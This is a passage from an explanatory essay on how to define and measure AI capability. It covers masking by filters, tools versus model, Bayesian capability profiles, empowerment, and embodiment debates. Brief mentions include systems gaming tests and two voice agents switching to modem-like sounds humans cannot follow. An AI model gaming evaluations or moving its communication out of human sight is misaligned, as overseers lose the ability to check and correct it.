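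Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the function that scores each possible next token. Their "background conditions" include the software that splits text into tokens, the rule for picking the next token, the prompts and any filters on the output. If a filter blocked every harmful answer, the model plus the filter would lack the ability to produce one, but the model alone would keep it. Philosophers call this masking. A glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile, although it won't break when struck. Unplugging a network cable similarly masks an ability.

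Harding and Sharadin argue that when two models are compared, each should be tested under the conditions in which it does best. Giving both the same prompt is not automatically fair, because a prompt that suits one may hold the other back and hide its competence. A prompt that contains the answer would produce the best score, but the tester discards that result because a model that copies an answer from its prompt isn't trying to solve the problem.

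Lehrer's example of the sweets is also the basis for an objection. If safety training were so effective that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, it would seem natural to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem. They suggest requiring that some action leading to X be practically available to the agent, an idea borrowed from recent work on people. For a language model, they measure availability by how probable the relevant strings of text are.

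Under that revision, the model at the waterworks is likely to produce a string that counts as diagnosing a worn bearing. But fitting a new bearing isn't available to it with text alone, however well it understands the job, because no string counts as doing that.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test for trying has limits. The test measures only behaviour, so it can't separate two abilities that always produce the same output. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test has nothing to vary. They think testers will sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings instead.

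Later work uses parts of this approach. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the definition and adds that the same capability can matter much more in a hospital than in a service that recommends films. *Just aware enough* (2026), on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, uses the distinction between generic and specific abilities to avoid crediting a system with an ability because it gamed a test, or denying that it has one because the tester overlooked the system's particular constraints.

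### Where the agent ends and its tools begin

Suppose an engineer keeps part numbers in a notebook. Naming the right part is a contextual capability while the engineer is carrying the notebook. If the notebook is at home, the capability is reachable, because the engineer can drive back and get it. If the notebook counts as part of the engineer, leaving it at home is more like forgetting the part numbers.

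Under what Harding and Sharadin call the fixed-point perspective, whatever stays the same in every test of a model may as well count as part of the model, and whatever varies is a background condition. If a company never runs its model without a search tool, for example, it can sensibly report results for the two together. A notebook that testers sometimes take away is a tool rather than part of the model.

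Without a rule like this, the line between a system and its affordances shifts, as it does in Sharkey and colleagues' framework. They count prompts, stored reference documents and scaffolding as parts of an AI system because these can change what it is able to do. But they also list scaffolding among the things that determine a system's affordances. This matters because, under their definitions, new affordances don't change a system's absolute capabilities, so new scaffolding can change them only if it counts as part of the system.

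A rule about where to draw the line doesn't settle who deserves the credit. Kittle quotes a conversation about a patient whose hands are so crippled that she can write only by touching the keys of a very sensitive keyboard with a wand. Her husband says she is able to write, and her doctor is astonished. She needs the equipment, but we would still credit her, rather than the keyboard, with writing her notes.

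The online calculator is different because it does the arithmetic itself. A ten-line program that copied numbers into it would still get the sums right, whereas the patient's notes would make no sense if someone who didn't know the language wrote them. The model only has to recognise that a problem calls for addition. Most tools fall somewhere between the keyboard and the calculator. A pressure gauge, for example, does the measuring, but the engineer still has to know what the reading means.

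Harding and Sharadin's test for trying doesn't detect when a model relies on another system's skill. Suppose a scaffold passes a model's text to a robot that is an expert mechanic. An employee asks for a new bearing, the model writes "replace the bearing", and the robot does it. The model's output changes if the employee asks for a new motor instead, but not if the employee only rewords the request. The model therefore passes both parts of the test, and since the robot succeeds every time, the model seems able to replace bearings. Harding and Sharadin could reply that scaffolding this elaborate creates a new, larger system, as they say of complex chains of models, and that the ability belongs to that system. This reply is reasonable, but it means that a claim about what "the model" can do with a robot is a claim about the model and the robot together.

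### Can absolute capability include everything?

Absolute capability covers what a system could do with any hypothetical set of affordances, including very powerful tools. Suppose one such tool is a machine that carries out whatever task is at hand when someone presses its one button. Any program, engineer or trained animal that can press a button is then absolutely capable of everything, so the concept, taken literally, can't be used to rank them.

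Kittle considers a similar objection to his own account. If any circumstances can define an ability, then a mediocre tennis player is able to beat a grand slam champion when the champion is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts that the player has this ability, which someone who has never held a racquet might lack. But it is a different ability from being able to beat a champion, and having the first is no reason to think that the player has the second.

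The same answer works for AI systems if the description of a capability includes the affordances. "Can add six-digit numbers" is incomplete, but a tester can check "can add six-digit numbers with no tools" and "can add six-digit numbers with a calculator" as separate claims. Absolute capability is still a useful reminder that a model might be able to do more with other connections than with its present ones, but using it to compare a model with the engineer requires a stated list of affordances.

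Assessing an ability against all possible circumstances, including deserts and the surface of the moon, doesn't help either. Such an ability would require success in a suitable share of them, and Kittle points out that people hardly ever mean to ascribe that. Narrow abilities are often the useful ones. He describes a nervous learner, Dan, who can drive only on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic. Dan is the right person to ask to move some boxes down such a road on a sunny Sunday. Likewise, a model that can diagnose pumps only from complete typed readings is a good diagnostician for a waterworks that always provides them.

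### Inferring abilities from success and failure

Most tasks need several abilities, so a failure doesn't show which one was missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to infer this from the pattern of results over many tasks with different demands.

They first applied it to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. Their data covered 68 agents on 69 tasks. Rewards varied in size, distance and direction, so finding one took both navigation and eyesight. Leaving out some details, the chance of success is

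$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(n - d) \times \sigma(v - z)$$

where $n$ is the agent's navigation ability, $d$ is how much navigation the task demands, $v$ is visual ability and $z$ is how much eyesight the task demands. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns each margin into a number between 0 and 1. An ability 2 units above the demand gives 0.88, and one 2 units below gives 0.12. An agent with a comfortable margin on both has a 78% chance of success ($0.88 \times 0.88$), while an agent that navigates well but sees poorly has about 10% ($0.88 \times 0.12$). The two numbers are multiplied because neither ability makes up for lack of the other. The full model also allows for random noise and for a preference for turning left or right.

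The calculation then works backwards from an agent's results to its abilities. It starts with no strong assumption about those abilities and gives more weight to the combinations that best predict the results. If the agent fails once to find a small, distant reward, the cause could be poor eyesight or difficulty with distance. If it also finds large rewards at any distance but misses small ones nearby, the cause is almost certainly poor eyesight.

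An agent called Juohmaru succeeded on 54% of tasks, and did worse as rewards became smaller and farther away. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3, give or take 1.08. The units come from the tasks, so the estimate describes how far away a reward the agent can get. Unlike an IQ score, it doesn't depend on how other agents did. For agents with middling success rates, the estimates also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agents' average scores did.

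Burden and colleagues then tried a harder case, object permanence, which is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. They split into two teams. One invented 30 simulated agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other had to infer these from the test results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It spotted single weaknesses in otherwise able agents well, but it missed the "fraudsters", which relied on tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible.

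The second team's model was wrong about an agent that had object permanence only in tasks that involved cups. The model did not include the type of task, so it attributed the agent's failures in other tasks to a general lack of object permanence and to difficulty with platforms. For the 13 agents whose design used only features that the model included, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents.

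*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates profiles of this kind, covering eight abilities, for several much more capable AI systems. The profiles have broadly the same shape and differ mainly in overall level. Semantic memory (knowledge of general facts), language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities, and planning actions, instrumental reasoning and object permanence are among the weakest.

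When a system has few means of action, the list of demands has to include the means that each task requires. Suppose a tester gives a model without a network connection some reasoning problems and some problems that need a web search, but records only how much reasoning each one takes. The model will fail the search problems, and the calculation will attribute those failures to its reasoning, just as it attributed failures to the wrong ability in the agent that understood cups. If the tester also records which tasks need a connection, those failures no longer lower the estimate of the model's reasoning. They provide no evidence about its skill at searching, so that estimate stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

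## Measuring how much an agent can do through a given channel

How much the model at the waterworks can do through text depends on the reader. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to study communication, can measure these differences of degree, which we miss if we only sort tasks into those the model can and can't do.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed treating an agent's actions as messages sent through a channel to what the agent later observes. The paper's measure, also called empowerment, is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information the actions could carry.

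The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose you want to know what condition the pump will be in tomorrow, and somebody tells you what the agent is about to do. The mutual information between the action and the later state is how much that reduces your uncertainty, on average. Empowerment is the largest value it can take:

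$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \big]$$

where

- $s$ is the present situation;
- $A$ is the action, or a whole sequence of actions, which the agent chooses with probabilities $p(a)$;
- $S'$ is the later state, or the agent's observation of it;
- $H(S' \mid s)$ is the uncertainty about the later state before you know the action. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and eight equally likely states have 3;
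- $H(S' \mid A, s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you do know it.

When each action leads to one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. If the reader will make whichever of eight repairs the model names, the model's empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If two of those repairs leave the pump in the same condition, there are seven outcomes, and empowerment is $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits.

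A model's empowerment is lower when its reader is unreliable. Suppose there are two possible repairs, and the reader makes the one the model recommends 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The model's empowerment is then 0.531 bits, compared with 1 bit if the reader always followed the recommendation. If the reader chooses by tossing a coin, the model's empowerment is zero.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states that an agent can bring about. They calculated it for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where 20% of attempted moves went in a random direction. Over three actions, the effective number of states was about 5 in the worst positions they plotted and about 16 in the best. Empowerment was lower in the corners than in the centre. It also rose near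 a waiting passenger, because picking someone up gave the taxi another way to change the state.

The measure concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does so. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have even with no bottle to open. They say it applies to any kind of body, and cite earlier examples as different as money in a bank account and the sugar around a bacterium. This generality makes it attractive for comparing an engineer with a language model, although the comparison needs care.

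The original definition counts only influence that the agent can perceive. A model that receives no information about what happened to the pump has zero empowerment in this sense, even if its advice restored the village's water. For comparing agents, it is usually better to take $S'$ as the state of the world, as some later versions do.

The answer also depends on how far ahead you look and how finely you distinguish outcomes. If every scratch on the casing makes a different outcome, the engineer's empowerment is enormous. If all that counts is whether the pump runs, it is at most 1 bit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, who propose measuring empowerment per joule of energy, accordingly treat their numbers as relative to a benchmark and comparable only under the same stated conventions. (Other agents matter too, since their actions act as interference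 on the channel, as Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, show.)

### A hundred tokens and two outcomes

Suppose the model may write exactly 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each token can carry at most $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.61$ bits, so the message can carry at most about 1,561 bits. The number of possible messages has 470 digits, though nearly all are gibberish.

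Suppose that after reading the message the employee will replace either the bearing or the motor. Up to 1,561 bits reach the screen, but the effect on the pump is at most 1 bit, because the message can affect the pump only through the employee's choice between two options. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, the principle in information theory that when one thing affects another only through a third, it can't convey more information than the third carries.

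The model's influence over one choice between two pump repairs is at most 1 bit. If the employee also lets the model choose the hour of the day to start, there are 48 possible outcomes and the limit rises to 5.6 bits. For ten separate yes-or-no decisions, it is 10 bits. The 1-bit limit assumes that the message affects only the choice of repair. But the employee might also remember the message and repeat it to a colleague who is willing to do many more things, and the model would then have more influence than a count of two repairs suggests.

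### What a controller needs

Having few possible responses is a handicap when there are many ways for things to go wrong. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), expressed this as the law of requisite variety, which Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, write as

$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R$$

Here $V$, the variety of a set, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable things in it. $D$ is the set of disturbances, $R$ the set of the regulator's responses, and $O$ the set of outcomes. Girolami and colleagues give the example of a car driver, who needs brakes for when somebody steps into the road, wipers for when it rains, and in general enough controls to deal with everything that might happen.

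The law assumes that if the regulator always responds in the same way, all the variety of the disturbances shows up in the outcomes. Suppose a pump can fail in eight ways (3 bits), and any given repair would leave it in a different final condition for each fault. If the employee is willing to make only two kinds of repair (1 bit), at least four final conditions (2 bits) remain possible. Even with better advice, the pump can't reliably end up in the one condition that the village wants.

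A regulator also has to know what is wrong. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, take the uncertainty about a system's state as a measure of its disorder and prove that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \leq \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X; C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the greatest reduction in disorder that a controller can achieve without observing the system, $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the reduction it achieves when it does observe, and $I(X; C)$ is the information it gathers about the system's state $X$. Each bit that the controller gathers therefore adds at most one bit to what it could have achieved blind.

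In the simplest example, the system is in one of two states and the controller can either leave it alone or switch it to the other. A pump with a single button that toggles it on and off works like this. If the pump is equally likely to be on or off, someone in another room can't improve the odds, because the odds stay even whether or not they press the button. Looking at the pump gives them 1 bit of information, which is enough to make sure it is running. If they instead rely on a colleague who gets the pump's state wrong one time in ten, the colleague's report gives them 0.531 bits. The pump then ends up running 90% of the time, which reduces the disorder from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, the largest reduction the bound permits.

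Touchette and Lloyd explain that the controller needs information here because its actions only swap the two states, and that an action forcing both states into one would work without that information. For example, someone pressing a switch marked "on" doesn't need to check whether it is already on. How much an agent has to know therefore depends partly on the actions available to it.

For a model that acts through text, the bound means that a reader's willingness to follow its instructions doesn't make up for a poor report to the model. Suppose the eight faults are equally likely, each needs a different repair, and the typed readings rule out four of them. Even if the employee will make any repair the model names, the first repair will work at most one time in four.

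Less disorder isn't always an improvement, since a pump that is certain to stay broken has no disorder. Girolami and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also object to measuring control by the number of reachable states, because what matters is whether the desirable states are among them.

### From influence to goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, bring desirable states into the measure. They want AI systems to protect people's ability to get what they want, without having to know what that is, so they consider a wide range of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, and the agent attains it when the world enters one of them. For each goal $g$ they calculate

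$$C(s, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if everything is over and } s \text{ is not in } g \\ \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[C(s', g)\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states $s'$ that could come next if the agent pursued $g$, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later success count for slightly less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in three steps scores 0.97. Apart from this discount, $C$ is the probability that the agent would reach the goal if it tried, which is what goal attainment means here.

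Goal attainment depends on the agent as well as the channel. Empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviour, so a capable model and a random letter generator have the same empowerment at the same keyboard. Heitzig and Potham instead model how the agent would actually behave, with its limited knowledge and its mistakes. They had people in mind, but the calculation works for any agent whose behaviour under a given goal we can predict or test.

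The channel still sets a limit. Suppose the village might want any one of eight water pressures, and the employee will set the pump to only two of them. An agent given each of the eight goals in turn could attain only two, so its average attainment can't exceed 25%, however clever it is. An employee who distinguishes only two messages but responds unpredictably, so that all eight pressures are possible, doesn't raise the limit. For each message, the probabilities of the eight pressures add up to 1, so the agent's best chances of attaining the eight goals add up to at most 2.

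To combine the goals into one number, Heitzig and Potham define an agent's individual power as

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s, g)^{\zeta}$$

An agent that can choose among $k$ goals and is certain to achieve whichever it chooses has $\log_2 k$ bits. A larger exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) gives more weight to reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With that value, an agent certain to achieve either of two goals has 1 bit, while an agent with a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four goals it chooses has 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, both agents would have 1 bit.

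Individual power and empowerment are both measured in bits, but they are not interchangeable. With the reader who follows nine recommendations in ten, the model's empowerment is 0.531 bits. The model attains either goal 90% of the time, so with an exponent of 1 its individual power is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9) \approx 0.85$ bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that in one-step choices like this, with an exponent of 1 and one goal for each outcome, a perfectly rational agent's individual power is never below its empowerment.

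### How attainment and empowerment fit together

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connected the two measures in November 2026. Between them they placed a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer who watches events unfold could learn about the goal that the agent was pursuing. They proved that

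$$B \;\leq\; \text{goal revelation} \;\leq\; \text{influence of actual behaviour} \;\leq\; \text{empowerment}$$

$B$ is a floor that they calculate from goal attainment. For $N$ mutually exclusive and equally likely goals, and with an exponent of 1,

$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e \log_2 (N - 1)$$

where $e$ is the average failure rate and $h(e)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $e$. If the agent does no better than random guessing, the floor is zero.

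If an agent usually attains its goals, an observer who always guesses that the agent wanted whatever it got will usually be right. Events must therefore carry a good deal of information about the goal, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because the goal can affect events only through the agent's actions. Events can't carry more information about the goal than those actions do, and the agent's actual behaviour can't convey more than the best possible behaviour would.

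With eight exclusive goals, perfect attainment requires a channel of at least 3 bits. The chain gives a fairly loose limit in less extreme cases. For a 1-bit channel and eight goals, it caps average attainment at about 63%, though counting outcomes has already shown that the limit is 25%. The chain is still useful because it also applies to noisy channels and long interactions, where outcomes can't simply be counted.

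An agent can have high empowerment and still be unable to attain any of its goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove with a board of switches. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls work. In one arrangement, the person can flip any one of seven switches at each step, or none, but the switches have no effect on any of the goals, so the person can attain none of them. Empowerment is still 9 bits, because the person has eight choices at each of three steps. In the other arrangement, the switches do not work, but the person can bring about whichever goal they like. Empowerment is then only about 3.70 bits, because there are just 13 possible courses of events (one of four goals at one of three steps, or nothing). A robot built to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement.

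Their other counterexample has two possible goals. The interface delivers the one the person is pursuing 90% of the time, and otherwise produces the same failure whichever goal it was. An observer who sees the outcome learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If the interface is rewired so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, an observer who knows about the rewiring still learns 0.9 bits, because the outcome identifies the goal just as well as before, but the person's attainment falls from 90% to 0. A model could be in this position if its reader always did the opposite of what it clearly recommended.

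The person in this example behaves the same way under both wirings. Most people would soon press the other button if they could see the result and try again. This limits the example as a picture of intelligent agents, but it does show that legible behaviour isn't the same as success.

Revelation can also be low because different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of observable behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about which goal the agent has.

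Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then compared the measures in situations that were not designed to make them differ. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations in which a person had eight possible actions and five possible outcomes, all of them goals. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average revelation 0.497 and the average floor 0.274. The situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the situation with the highest revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. Even under these favourable conditions, measuring an agent's influence is a poor way to find where it would best attain its goals.

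### The share of the attainable

If a channel limits every agent that uses it, a low score may reflect the channel or the agent. One way to separate them is to divide what an agent attains by the most that any agent could attain through the same channel, with the same information:

$$\text{share of the attainable} = \frac{\sum_g C_{\text{agent}}(g)}{\sum_g C_{\text{best}}(g)}$$

Suppose the model and the engineer each receive the eight goals about water pressure. The model acts through the reader who will set only two pressures, while the engineer can set all eight but sometimes makes mistakes. The figures for their results are invented.

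| | Model, through one reader | Engineer, on site |
|---|---|---|
| Attained on average | 20% | 60% |
| Best possible | 25% | 100% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of the attainable | 80% | 60% |
| Share after subtracting chance | 60% | 54% |

The engineer gets three times as much done, and the model makes better use of a worse position. Both facts belong in a comparison, because they answer different questions. The last row subtracts the random score from both the attained and the best possible score before dividing, and most of the model's lead disappears. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a similar comparison with chance when goals overlap. They set how often people reach the goal they pursue against how often a typical course of events would satisfy a goal anyway.)

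The calculation needs the best possible score, which is easy to find for eight pressures and two settings but not for repairing software or running a waterworks. Testers can instead use the best score anyone has achieved so far. A better score may be possible, so the resulting share is an upper estimate and may fall when someone sets a new record.

A larger problem is that dividing by the best score doesn't adjust for difficulty. Choosing correctly between two settings is easier than choosing among eight, so the model's 80% may have taken less intelligence than the engineer's 60%. The share is most informative when both agents use the same channel. Across different channels, it mainly measures how much each agent could still improve.

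### Why a narrow channel can hide differences

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A child can learn to play this way in an afternoon, and after that neither a chess grandmaster nor the best AI system could beat them. All three can play as well as the game allows, so it can't show which of them is the most intelligent, a limitation testers call a ceiling effect.

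A cautious reader can limit how well a model appears to perform. Suppose the employee at the waterworks will only restart the pump or telephone the engineer. An apprentice with a week's training might choose correctly 98% of the time. A model that identifies the exact bearing, its part number and why it wore out might manage 99%, because telephoning the engineer is still the right response to almost any serious fault. Judging by results at the waterworks, an observer would think the two were about equally good.

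How well a channel separates agents by skill depends on the number and difficulty of the decisions as well as the channel's width. The opening player has 9 possible moves in noughts and crosses and 20 in chess, or 3.2 bits against 4.3, yet chess separates players over a very wide range of skill because a game takes many moves and good ones are hard to find. Even a 1-bit channel can separate two agents if the questions are hard enough and there are plenty of them. In a set of 20 yes-or-no questions, an agent that answers 95% correctly will typically beat one that answers 90% correctly by a single question, which could easily be luck. In a set of 1,000, it will win by about 50, a margin almost certainly too large to be luck.

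If two agents get the same score through a narrow channel, that is weak evidence that they are equally intelligent. Before concluding that they are, a tester should check that some agents do clearly worse on the same tasks and that a higher score was possible.

### How fast people and models produce output

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour as a whole conveys about 10 bits per second. They work out how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister explained in an interview with The Transmitter that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second,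 and 1,000 is roughly $2^{10}$.

Other activities give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so a champion who inspected one for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A record for memorising binary digits works out to 4.9 bits per second, and playing the computer game StarCraft professionally to about 10. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's table are 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects.

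The information rate measured for speech depends on what you count. Zheng and Meister list speech at 39 bits per second in their table, but they also calculate 13 for someone narrating at a comfortable pace. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites almost the same two figures for different levels of language, about 39 at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

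A more serious objection, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, comes from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei still accepts the findings on conscious tasks, calling them "airtight" in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

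Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that when someone turns a face of a Rubik's cube, the estimate counts only their choice of face. It leaves out how they position their fingers, adjust their grip and correct by touch. So 10 bits per second is a sensible figure for comparing a person's writing with a model's, but it would greatly understate the engineer's advantage over a model in fitting a bearing.

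The interface also affects how much a person can convey. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, an experiment on pointing at targets, people conveyed about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and only 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain-computer interface. This difference reflects the interface rather than a change in their intelligence.

Commercial language models write far faster than people type. An ordinary speed is 100 tokens a second. At about four characters per token and 1 bit per character, that is 400 bits per second, as much as forty typists produce. The theoretical maximum for 100 tokens is the 1,561 bits calculated earlier, but comparing that with the typist's rate would be unfair, because only the typist's rate accounts for the predictability of English. The company that runs the model can also run thousands of copies at once.

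A person reading at 28 to 45 bits per second needs between 9 and 14 seconds to read what the model wrote in one second. Machines talking to each other also don't have to use a language people understand. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents speaking English each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

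None of these rates measures importance. Jiang points out that a few words can call up a lot of shared knowledge, so a small message can have a rich meaning. The value of a message depends on its consequences. The invariant subspace problem was a yes-or-no question, so its answer carries at most 1 bit, and anyone could have guessed it. The valuable part was the proof, and a good typist could copy five pages of ordinary text in less than half an hour. All 9 bits of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' switchboard affect nothing that anyone cares about, but one correct bit sent to whoever decides whether to evacuate the valley below a failing dam could save thousands of lives.

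## Whether lacking a body means lacking intelligence

The model at the waterworks has never seen a bearing or felt a pump vibrate. So far, its lack of hands has counted only as a limit on what it can do. Some philosophers, psychologists and roboticists think that lacking a body also limits what a system can understand. On their view the model's "worn bearing" is no more a diagnosis than the same words in a crossword. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

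1. Words mean something to a system only if something connects them to the world outside language.
2. Only sensing and acting with a body can make that connection.
3. A language model has no body to sense or act with.
4. So words mean nothing to a language model, and its fluency isn't intelligence.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a system must understand meanings to be intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require this, since a system that reached its goals by manipulating symbols it didn't understand would score as high as one that did understand them.

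### The case for needing a body

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the symbols in a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, rather than only to the people who read them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols. Harnad considers this difficult but not hopeless for someone who already knows another language, because codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, and that a machine that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

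In Harnad's solution, a learner first connects words to things through the senses. After seeing many horses, the learner picks out the features that reliably distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name to those features. Other words can then be learned from definitions, so someone who has handled balls and rings can learn what a ball bearing is without seeing one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the circle of words defined by other words ends once the learner has grounded enough of the defining words, which raises the question of how many are enough.

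In 1990, Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, an older kind of program that follows explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and proposed using them to learn the features of horses. Language models are neural networks, but Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pose a similar problem for networks trained only on text, though they think such networks can solve it. Harnad (2024), however, argues in *Language Writ Large* that ChatGPT does not understand, because it has no direct link through senses and movement to the things its words refer to. He admits to being surprised by how well it does without one. He prefers a test that would require a robot to match people in what they can do as well as in what they can say.

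The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and dismissed typed input and output altogether. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argues that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He cites evolutionary history as support. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that language and reasoning are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

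Brooks was right that moving about in the world is hard for machines, often harder than chess or mathematics. But developers have since produced systems that do research mathematics without ever having learned to walk. Our ancestors had to survive at every stage of evolution, so moving and sensing had to come first whether or not reasoning depends on them. Brooks called his hypothesis empirical, and these systems' mathematical work is evidence against it. "Elephants Don't Play Chess" argues that it is unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it doesn't play chess, and it seems just as unfair to dismiss a chess player's intelligence because it can't lift a log.

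Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones, writing in The Conversation, base their case on affordances in Gibson's original sense, which depend on a creature's body. When they tested GPT-3, an early language model, it chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a sandwich wrapper for covering your hair at work. Glenberg and Jones say people know better because they have hands that fold paper and hair that needs covering. They say a model can fake this knowledge only if it has read something similar.

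GPT-4 answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggest that its size, its training on images or earlier exposure to the questions may explain this. They then found a new question that it got wrong. Asked whether a cup or a light bulb would hold water better with its bottom cut off, GPT-4 chose the cup. Both models are now old, so their answers matter less than how to interpret them. If every failure is a sign that the model lacks a body and every success is fakery, no answer could count against the theory. Varying the objects would be a better test, similar to Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. If a model's answer depends on the properties that let a paper map fan coals, it should change when the map is printed on netting, but not when the map shows Spain instead of France.

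David Watkins and Stefanie Tellex borrow Brooks's elephant for a book chapter, which they summarise in Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026). They consider language models extremely sophisticated "calculators" for words, and reject Alan Turing's idea that a text conversation is a sufficient test of intelligence. The comparison with a calculator is reasonable for a model that writes a sonnet on request, but harder to apply to one that found a counterexample mathematicians had been seeking for decades, because nobody could have told it which steps to take.

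### Acquiring intelligence, having it and showing it

A body might be necessary to acquire intelligence, to have it, or to show it to others. These claims are easy to confuse, but people with severe physical restrictions help us distinguish them.

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious and can usually see, hear and think, but can't speak or move their limbs, most often because of a stroke in the brainstem. Many can still blink or move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, with an assistant who recited the alphabet until he blinked his left eye to choose a letter. An average word took about two minutes, long enough for an advanced typist to write 240 words.

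Bauby's book shows that a person who can move only one eyelid can still be highly intelligent and use that eyelid to show it. But showing intelligence requires some channel. In total locked-in syndrome, even the eyes are paralysed, so a person may be thinking clearly while nobody at the bedside can tell.

His case is no evidence about whether anyone could become intelligent without a body, because he had spent 43 years learning with a healthy one. He could also still see and hear. A text-only model has a similarly narrow output, though it writes thousands of times faster, but it never learned through a body. Bauby's friends also had good reason to think he was intelligent before he blinked a word, whereas people have to judge a model's intelligence from what it writes.

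People disabled since birth or infancy provide better evidence about learning. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan was born with cerebral palsy and could control little more than his head and eyes. He typed with a pointer strapped to his forehead, and won a major British literary prize for a book published in 1987. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. So people can develop great intelligence without skilled hands or without sight. But Nolan could see, Saunderson could handle things, and both grew up among people who talked to them.

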